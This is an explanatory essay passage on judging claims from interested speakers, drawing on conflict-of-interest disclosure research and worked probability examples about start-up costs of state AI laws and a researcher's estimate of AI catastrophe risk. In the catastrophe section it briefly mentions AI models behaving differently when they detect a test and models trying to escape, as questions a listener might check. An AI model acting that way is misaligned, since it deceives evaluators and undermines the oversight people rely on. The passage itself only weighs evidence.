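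Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make face-to-face advice harder to refuse. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found in six experiments that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but could feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation or deny the adviser a benefit. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. If a donor mentions his own investments over dinner, a legislator might want to wait until the next day before promising anything.

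Part of the difficulty, as Don Moore explained in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, is that a patient who learns that a drug company pays her doctor will guess that the money influences him but won't know by how much. Moore would rather remove conflicts than disclose them, though disclosure can sometimes remove them too. In later experiments, advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict often turned it down when they knew they would have to reveal it.

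Unlike the people guessing at coins, who had no prior loyalty to their advisers, voters and legislators are often loyal to one side and may discount the other too much and their own too little. A listener can guard against both errors by writing down an estimate before hearing who makes the claim, and by applying the same percentage discounts to allies and opponents.

### A claim from each side

All this reduces to a short procedure:

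1. Check whatever can be checked, no matter who said it.
2. For the rest, estimate how often this speaker would make the claim if it were true and if it were false. Treat a speaker with secret funders as a paid advocate.
3. Ask what evidence the speaker would have left out, and look for it.
4. Count people who share a funder or an employer as little more than one speaker.

**The cost of state AI laws.** In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call bad government policy the greatest threat to technology start-ups. Opponents of AI rules now often make the narrower claim that state AI laws impose heavy costs on start-ups.

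A listener can check much of the claim that AI regulation burdens start-ups. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose few or no duties on almost all start-ups, so the claim is mostly wrong about the direct costs of those two laws. Other state laws, such as those on chatbots or hiring software, can apply to much smaller firms, and a company that sells in many states has to pay somebody to read them all.

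Listeners have to rely on testimony to judge the size of that bill. A venture capital firm that invests in start-ups would call it heavy 95% of the time if it were and perhaps 80% if it weren't. These are the same illustrative figures as for the safety advocate. A listener who saw a 20% chance that the bill was heavy should therefore raise that to 23% after hearing the firm say so. Hearing the same claim from five investors in the same companies shouldn't move the estimate much further.

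Hearings give an incomplete picture of what regulation costs start-ups, because the companies with the largest legal bills are the most likely to appear and those that paid nothing have no reason to come. A survey of a random sample of start-ups, including those with no costs, would be better evidence than any number of founders' stories. An admission from Anthropic that complying with SB 53 had been expensive would also be better evidence, because the company supported the law.

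**The risk of catastrophe.** On the other side, Hubinger puts the risk at more than 10% within a decade. Nobody can check that figure, which Ha called a subjective probability with no verifiable calculation behind it. But a listener can check some of the reasons for it, such as whether current models behave differently when they detect a test and whether anyone has published a convincing plan for controlling much more capable models.

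Hubinger's interests are mixed. Strict rules could reduce Anthropic's value, while talk of AI's immense power could increase it, and alarm makes alignment research look more important. Self-selection matters at least as much, because researchers who think the risk is tiny seldom spend their careers on it. A likelihood ratio of 2, the same as for Coxon, seems generous enough. Samuel Marks made a similar statement that week, but his agreement adds little because he also works at Anthropic and has heard the same arguments.

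Alarming incidents also reach the public more easily than uneventful work does. A listener would want to know how many millions of hours models have worked without trying to escape, just as they would want to hear from start-ups with no legal bills.

Suppose the listener gives a 20% chance that Hubinger is roughly right, in which case the risk is 15%, and otherwise puts the risk at 1%. The listener's overall estimate starts at 3.8%. After Hubinger speaks, the 20% becomes 33% and the estimate rises to 5.7%. A second listener, who gave Hubinger only a 1% chance of being right, would raise their estimate from about 1.1% to 1.3%. Both listeners apply the same discount, but their final estimates differ by a factor of more than four because they disagreed before he spoke.
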